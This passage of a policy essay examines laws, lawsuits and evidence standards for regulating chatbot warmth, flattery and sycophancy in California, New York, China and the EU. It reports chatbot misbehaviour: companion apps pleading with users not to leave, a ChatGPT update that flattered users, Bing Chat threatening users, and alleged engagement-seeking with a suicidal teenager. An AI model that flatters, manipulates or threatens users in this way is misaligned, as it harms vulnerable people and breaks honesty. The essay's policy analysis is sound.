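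- claiming to be conscious, human or capable of emotion
- simulating romantic interest
- claiming a special understanding of the child
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- discouraging breaks
- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going
- giving "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context"

Operators must also assess the risk of foreseeable harm before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and document measures to reduce it. Unless a parent changes the settings, children can chat for up to an hour at a time and two hours a day. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can also sue, but only for actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. Foreseeability and causation therefore still matter, even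 though the law lists banned behaviours.

These duties begin on 1 July 2027. The same law deletes the earlier protections for known minors, including the three-hour reminders, and sets no later date for the deletion. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so the reminders appear to lapse for six months before the new rules replace them.

Since November 2025, New York too has required AI companion operators to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). Operators must also remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human (WSHU, 2025). On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much broader law for under-18s, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

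New York's new law, set out in the State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), covers nearly any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive replies, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. It lists 12 unsafe features, including suggesting that the chatbot is human or has emotions, implying a personal or professional relationship, taking the role of an authority figure, offering personal opinions or emotional appeals, and engaging in "flattery or sycophancy". Operators must keep these features off until they have checked that a user is an adult. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and can ask a court to order the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

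New York's and California's rules on flattery differ in what they cover. New York doesn't define flattery or sycophancy and has no exception for harmless praise, so a chatbot that called a child's clumsy birthday poem wonderful could break the law. California's wording would probably allow that. But California's clause mentions only praise and flattery, not agreement, so it might not cover a chatbot that told a teenager they were right in a quarrel without complimenting them. This kind of affirmation had the clearest effect on people in the flattery experiments, and New York's word "sycophancy" is more likely to cover it.

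The Business Council of New York State says the bill defines chatbots too broadly and warns that it would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

China's rules protect both adults and children from flattery. Five agencies issued them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Work assistants, question-answering services and educational tools are exempt unless they offer such interaction. According to City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), providers must not aim to replace users' social contact, control their psychology or make them dependent. They may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives,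 and must remind all users of the time after every two hours of continuous use.

Translations differ on whether excessive flattery is banned on its own. The Japanese version appears to ban it only when it induces dependence or addiction and thereby damages users' real relationships. The English summary in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) joins the parts with "or", which suggests that excessive catering to users is enough. Under the Japanese wording, a regulator would need evidence of harm to relationships, which is much harder to get than evidence of flattery.

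The Chinese rule on leaving is clearer. When a user asks to quit, the service must stop promptly and must not prolong the conversation to keep them. This covers the pleas and hooks in the farewell experiments without requiring anyone to decide what counts as manipulation. Fines are capped at 200,000 yuan even when users' lives or health are harmed, which is small for a large company, but regulators can also suspend a service.

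| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Whom it protects | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | In force | Everyone | Tactic, but only with a harmful outcome |
| California, SB 243 | In force | All users, with extra duties for minors | Outcome (self-harm), plus disclosure |
| California, Adam's Law | Signed; main duties from July 2027 | Minors | Persona and tactics, plus foreseeable harm |
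| New York, 2025 law | In force | All users | Outcome (self-harm), plus disclosure |
| New York, 2026 law | Signed; in force from January 2027 | Minors | Persona and tactics |
| China, Interim Measures | In force | All users, with extra duties for minors | Tactics and outcomes; persona for minors |

None of these rules directly addresses a chatbot that sounds more confident than it should. New York's ban on authority roles comes closest, but a chatbot can state a false answer with complete certainty without claiming to be a doctor or a teacher.

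### The lawsuits

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in October 2024, was the first wrongful-death suit in the United States against an AI company, according to the plaintiff's lawyers. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following months of conversations with its characters. She argued that the company had designed the characters to seem human and to keep him attached.

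In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and allowed product liability claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction favours claims about personality features, which are part of the design. In January 2026, the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the death.

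*Raine v. OpenAI* tests similar claims against a general-purpose chatbot. Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025, and his parents sued that August. Their complaint alleges strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn. Fortune (2025) reports the allegation that OpenAI's systems recognised how serious the conversations were but put continued engagement before his safety.

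OpenAI's answer focuses on causation. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says ChatGPT directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. Earlier risk factors make it harder to show that he would have lived if the chatbot had behaved differently, but they do not rule out causation, since a product can injure someone who was already vulnerable.

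Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, almost two weeks before OpenAI released the update that made ChatGPT conspicuously flattering, so his parents have to rely on how GPT-4o behaved before that update. OpenAI later admitted that its release checks included no test for sycophancy, which may still help them show carelessness if the same was true of earlier versions.

The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (3 February 2026) grouped *Raine* with 11 other ChatGPT cases, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. The order paused all 12 cases until a judge took charge of them, but it did not consider whether ChatGPT was defective. The petition to group the cases alleges several defects, including heightened sycophancy, human-like mannerisms, lasting memory of personal details and pressure to keep talking. Another of the cases concerns Amaurie Lacey, who died at 17. In Tech Justice Law's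 *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, his father's lawyers describe a chatbot that responded with "affection, flattery, and empathy".

Listing the features together helps the argument that the product as a whole was dangerous, but it makes the effect of any single feature harder to determine. A jury could find ChatGPT defective because it kept talking to someone in crisis, without deciding whether its warmth caused harm. In that case, a verdict for the families would not establish that warmth, or even sycophancy, predictably injures people.

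In a separate federal case, a man's estate claims that ChatGPT drove him to kill his mother and himself. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025) reports that in April 2026 a judge allowed the case to proceed alongside a state case brought by the mother's estate. The judge ruled on whether the two cases overlapped, not on the chatbot's design.

States have also begun to sue. In October 2026, eight of them accused OpenAI of hurting children and deceiving adults in violation of consumer protection laws (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). In such cases, states can generally win by showing that a practice was likely to mislead consumers, without proving what caused a particular person's death. Experiments that measure average effects on many people are therefore probably more useful to the states than to the families.

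## What evidence would justify a rule

Legislators have to decide in advance for millions of users, usually on weaker evidence than a court has when it looks back at one injury. How much proof a rule needs depends on what people lose if the rule turns out to be a mistake. A harm that a developer can know in advance therefore does not always justify a rule, contrary to the fifth premise of the argument for regulating personality features. Makers of kitchen knives know that some customers will cut themselves, yet few people would want a law that makes knives blunt. A rule that burdens people little can be worth having before anyone is sure the harm is real.

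### Putting a price on a mistake

On average, a rule is worth its cost if

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the feature causes harm, *H* is the value of the harm the rule would then prevent, and *C* is the cost of the rule. A rule that costs a tenth of the harm it might prevent needs only a 10% chance that the harm is real. A rule that costs nine-tenths of it needs 90%.

Every number in the following example is invented. A warm chatbot has 10 million users. There is a 30% chance that it seriously harms 1,000 of them a year by agreeing with them too readily, a side effect of its training for warmth, and a 70% chance that it harms nobody. At $100,000 per case, the harm is either $100 million or nothing. A regulator considers three rules:

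- **Ban warmth.** This prevents all the harm, but each user loses comfort and ease of use worth $8 a year.
- **Make every developer reduce sycophancy.** This prevents 60% of the harm and costs $20 million.
- **Require a test, and the same repair only if the chatbot fails.** The test costs $2 million. It catches 80% of harmful chatbots and wrongly fails 10% of harmless ones.

| Rule | Average harm prevented | Average cost | Net result |
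|---|---|---|---|
| Ban warmth | $30 million | $80 million | −$50 million |
| Repair in every case | $18 million | $20 million | −$2 million |
| Test, then repair if needed | $14.4 million | $8.2 million | +$6.2 million |

In the last row, there is a 24% chance that the chatbot is harmful and fails the test (0.3 × 0.8), and a 7% chance that it is harmless but still fails (0.7 × 0.1). The developer therefore has a 31% chance of paying for the repair, so the expected repair cost is $6.2 million, plus $2 million for the test.

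With these numbers, the ban is worthwhile only if the chance of harm exceeds 80%, but the testing duty is worthwhile from about 12%. If the chance of harm falls between those figures, the testing duty is justified and the ban is not.

The result depends heavily on how bad the harm is. If each case cost $1 million instead of $100,000, the ban would gain $220 million and testing about $136 million. Someone who wants an early ban can accept the method and dispute the numbers. The sums also don't show that most of the users who would lose a pleasant chatbot are not the ones it would harm.

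*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. It distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing evidence.

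### Disclosure and publication

The least burdensome rule requires providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI. This takes only a sentence on the screen, so a realistic chance that some users would otherwise be misled is enough to justify it. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found this duty in all 12 of the American state laws they compared. But disclosure is a poor defence against flattery, since labelling replies as AI-written did not weaken their influence.

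A duty to publish how a company designed and tested a persona is more burdensome, mainly because it takes staff time and reduces secrecy. There is already evidence for such a duty. Experiments show that training meant to change a model's manner can also change what it tells people, so outsiders need to know what the company changed and what it checked.

Companies have a reason not to volunteer this evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns firms against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may later use the documents. They also describe how Bing Chat, which Microsoft launched in 2023, sometimes adopted an aggressive persona and threatened users. Microsoft never published a report on the decisions that led to this. A duty to keep and publish records would remove the advantage of staying silent. Casper and colleagues also want courts to be able to compare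 a company's records with those of its competitors.

One objection is that such records could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of collecting it.

### Testing before release

A testing requirement needs evidence that the feature could plausibly lead to harm and that a test can detect the problem. Sycophancy meets both conditions. Flattering replies changed how people judged their own quarrels, and researchers can count how often a model endorses a false belief or a harmful plan. Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require such audits before release.

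The rule should specify tests of behaviour, not personality questionnaires. Serapio-García warns in Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable yet act aggressively in real tasks.

California's new law for minors requires both outside checks and a risk assessment before release. According to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*, operators must undergo independent audits, and the findings go to the attorney general. An earlier version of the bill, summarised by CalMatters, required the assessment to include the results of any evaluation of each harm the bill covered.

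Cost is the main objection. In a California Assembly analysis of a bill on companion apps, the American Innovators Network argued that the bill would burden startups disproportionately, while the Children's Advocacy Institute thought it too weak. A legislature could exempt products with few users, but makers of small companion apps are likely to use the simple training methods that made models less accurate in the warmth experiment. A free standard test run by a public body would lower these makers' costs without exempting them.

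### Banning a tactic by name

A ban on a tactic needs stronger evidence because it limits what a chatbot can say. It would be justified if independent raters can reliably recognise the tactic, a randomised experiment shows that it changes what people do, and it has little honest use. Proof of serious injury is unnecessary if users would lose almost nothing without the tactic.

An AI companion's plea not to leave comes close to meeting all three conditions. The "before you go" hook also kept people longer, but a rule against it would need more careful wording because a chatbot might have a good reason to add something after a goodbye, such as a crisis line number. A sensible rule would ban withholding a message to delay someone's departure but allow urgent safety information.

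Evidence that an AI appeals to fear would not justify a rule, because some accurate warnings should be frightening, such as a warning that untreated high blood pressure can cause a stroke. The automated judge in Google's manipulation experiments was also only slightly better than chance on difficult examples, which is too unreliable a basis for fines.

### Limiting personas for children

Children may be less able to recognise manipulation, and the law already restricts many products for children on weaker proof than it would need for adults. But the evidence about chatbots comes mostly from adults. The month-long trial of friendliness enrolled only adults, and participants in the *Science* study of sycophancy were 38 on average. The New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduces bill* says the sponsor of New York's law used the most current research on AI companions and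 young users, but that research still leaves large gaps.

Evidence from adults, together with a good reason to think teenagers are at least as susceptible, is enough to justify a rule against a chatbot telling a 14-year-old that it loves them, because the child loses little if the worry proves unfounded. A rule that restricts something useful requires evidence from teenagers themselves.

New York's law does not make this distinction. Under the State Senate's text, companies must turn off, among other features for minors, the use of personal or health information that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. Read literally, this would stop a chatbot from remembering a teenager's nut allergy when it suggests a recipe the next day. The ban on personal opinions could cover an answer about which of two essay drafts is better. Justine Gluck of the nonprofit Future of Privacy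 Forum told Levy that the broad wording makes it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

The law offers a chance to collect the missing evidence. Researchers could compare teenagers in New York with teenagers in states without such a law, before and after the New York law takes effect in January, but they would need to start collecting data within weeks. The comparison would fail if companies changed their chatbots nationwide, and it would be too small to detect an effect on rare events such as suicide. It could still show whether teenagers slept more, used chatbots less or moved to unregulated ones.

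### Banning a trait outright

Banning a trait for all users is the most restrictive rule, since it removes harmless and helpful uses along with harmful ones. Justifying it would require evidence that the trait itself, at the levels found in real products, causes serious harm in many models, and that a narrower rule has failed or could not work.

The evidence on warmth falls far short of this standard. With content held constant, tone had no detectable effect on how people judged their own behaviour, and developers can reduce sycophancy without making a chatbot colder. Sycophancy is a better candidate for a rule, but a general ban would require judges to decide when praise is excessive. A limit on how often a chatbot endorses false medical claims would be easier to test and target more serious harm.

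### The case for acting early

Small effects matter when a product has many users. Suppose the flattering update of April 2025 had led one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users into a serious mistake each week. That would be 5,000 people a week, yet the effect would be much too small for any ordinary trial to detect, so there would be no point in waiting for one to find it.

Competition may not solve the problem either, because people tend to enjoy unwarranted praise and come back, whereas customers who buy a faulty kettle complain or switch brands. Cheng and colleagues therefore doubt that market forces alone will reduce sycophancy. The survey of 102 models found no rise in sycophancy over time, which makes a steady decline in quality less likely but does not show that the present level is safe.

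The companies also control much of the evidence. In a paper in *Science*, Amy Orben of the University of Cambridge and Nathan Matias of Cornell University describe a cycle in which companies underfund safety research and independent scientists lack the data to do it quickly. Governments then lack the proof they need to regulate, which gives companies less reason to pay for research. In the University of Cambridge's summary of the paper, Matias says some executives have allegedly refused to fund safety research without causal evidence, which they also declined to pay for.

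History offers some support. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, describes how tobacco companies drowned out independent research at critical moments. It also argues that early design choices can be hard to reverse. For example, a computer worm infected 5–10% of machines on the internet within a day in 1988, but the security weaknesses it exposed remained as the network grew.

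The comparison with the internet is weaker for chatbots' manners because OpenAI restored the older, less flattering ChatGPT in about a day, while no one could replace the internet's basic protocols so quickly. Users' attachments are harder to reverse, as the complaints about losing a friend after GPT-5's release showed. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not assume AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies.

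Some officials have accepted the case for acting under uncertainty. A California Senate analysis acknowledged that the full effects of children turning to AI instead of human connection are unknown, but noted that many studies call for safeguards as well as more research.

### The case for waiting

A warm chatbot may help a frightened person ask about a lump or talk about a bereavement. Those benefits are spread across many users and rarely make the news, so a regulator can easily overlook them. A rule on tone could also fail to prevent the harm, since a curt chatbot can still endorse harmful plans. Because effects differ between models, the same limit might protect users of one product and only annoy users of another.

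Rules about personality also restrict speech and choice. An adult who wants an affectionate companion, and knows it is a machine, can reasonably ask why the government should decide how it talks. In his 2025 veto message, which the California Legislature reproduces, Newsom made the related argument that young people cannot prepare for a world full of AI if the law prevents them from using it.

A ban can also send people elsewhere. In *Veto Request on NY S 9051 A 10379* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, urged Governor Hochul to reject New York's law. It warned that minors might move to foreign or underground services and that the law would effectively remove adaptive tutors and special education tools that use emotional engagement to motivate pupils. The group has a commercial interest in the outcome, but both predictions are testable.

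Independent scholars have also urged restraint. The World Happiness Report (2026) warns that policies based on overstated evidence can be ineffective or do unintended harm. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in 2024 that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence for the risks before adopting "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues object that five of the 17 had business interests in AI that the article did not disclose. Those undisclosed interests are a reason to read the argument carefully, but they do not refute it.

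Others ask how much risk AI adds to what people already face. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants new rules only once this marginal risk is understood. The question is fair for sycophancy, since friends flatter too, and people who used a sycophantic chatbot ended up no further apart in their decisions than people who used none. But a product that adds little risk on average can still be needlessly dangerous to a few people.

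*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) reports that researchers' disagreements about how social media causes harm have produced few, if any, concrete policy proposals. Governments may wait decades for scientists to agree on a mechanism, but they may regulate the wrong thing if they act without understanding it.

The two camps are closer on process rules than they sound, and their remaining dispute is mostly about bans. Bommasani was also a lead writer of the California report, which recommends policies that generate evidence, including third-party testing and a system for reporting harms.

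### Who should produce the evidence

Companies should pay for most of the testing, since they profit from the product and can change it. But they should not be the only ones who design the tests or interpret the results. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the danger of information capture, in which regulated companies gain control over decisions through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit. A small agency that receives 10,000 pages of a company's test reports may have no practical way to challenge them.

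Independent researchers are more credible but usually cannot get the data. Bommasani and colleagues recommend whistleblower protections and safe harbours, which protect outside evaluators from legal action when they test a system in good faith. Public reporting systems would help find harms that nobody thought to test for, but they cannot show how common those harms are or what caused them.

The most valuable data may come from the A/B tests that companies already run, which are randomised and enormous. Take the earlier invented example of an injury that affects 3 in 1,000 users of a neutral chatbot and 4 in 1,000 users of a warm one. By the standard formula for sample sizes, a trial would need about 55,000 people for each version:

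*n* = 7.84 × (0.003 × 0.997 + 0.004 × 0.996) ÷ 0.001²

That total is more than 50 times the number of people in the month-long trial of friendliness, but only about 0.02% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025. No university can recruit and pay that many people for months.

Besides preferences and return visits, a company could use the same random groups to compare how often people expressed a false belief with more confidence, said they had followed dangerous advice or showed signs of a crisis. It would miss some outcomes, such as strokes, because users rarely report them to a chatbot. With users' consent, researchers could follow up using a survey or medical records.

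A workable rule would require companies to keep the results of every A/B test of a chatbot's manner, including tests that found no effect, and to let approved researchers analyse them in a secure system with names removed. Giving researchers only the results a company prefers would do more harm than good. The rule should not require anyone to test a version the company already believes is harmful.

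To encourage companies to cooperate, Orben and Matias propose that regulators should need less evidence to start testing remedies if a company obstructs independent research and hides its own safety tests. Panels of experts, members of the public or affected groups would decide how much evidence is enough. The proposal removes the reward for secrecy, but it should apply only to temporary and reversible measures, because a company's refusal to share data is a reason for suspicion and does not in itself show that its chatbot hurts people.

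### Results that should change minds

People on each side could say in advance what evidence would persuade them. For someone who wants to limit warmth now, the most relevant study would have 20 models from different developers give users the same good and bad advice in warm and neutral tones over several months. It would include enough lonely users to analyse separately. If warmth reduced people's ability to reject bad advice by less than 2 percentage points, even at the upper end of the margin of error, both overall and among lonely users, a fair-minded supporter of limits on tone should drop them and concentrate on content.

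Even someone who wants to wait should find it hard to oppose a limit on sycophancy in medical and financial advice if independent researchers produced three results. They would use a company's A/B tests to show that a more sycophantic version led more people to stop taking prescribed medicine or to lose substantial savings. They would publish a forecast for the next model that proved correct. They would also find that a less sycophantic version prevented most of the harm and that users liked it almost as much. These results would answer the objections about content, variation between models and lost benefits.

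Neither result would change the mind of someone who thinks a machine should never express affection, or someone who thinks the state should never restrict what an adult chooses to read. Those positions do not depend on the size of the effects.
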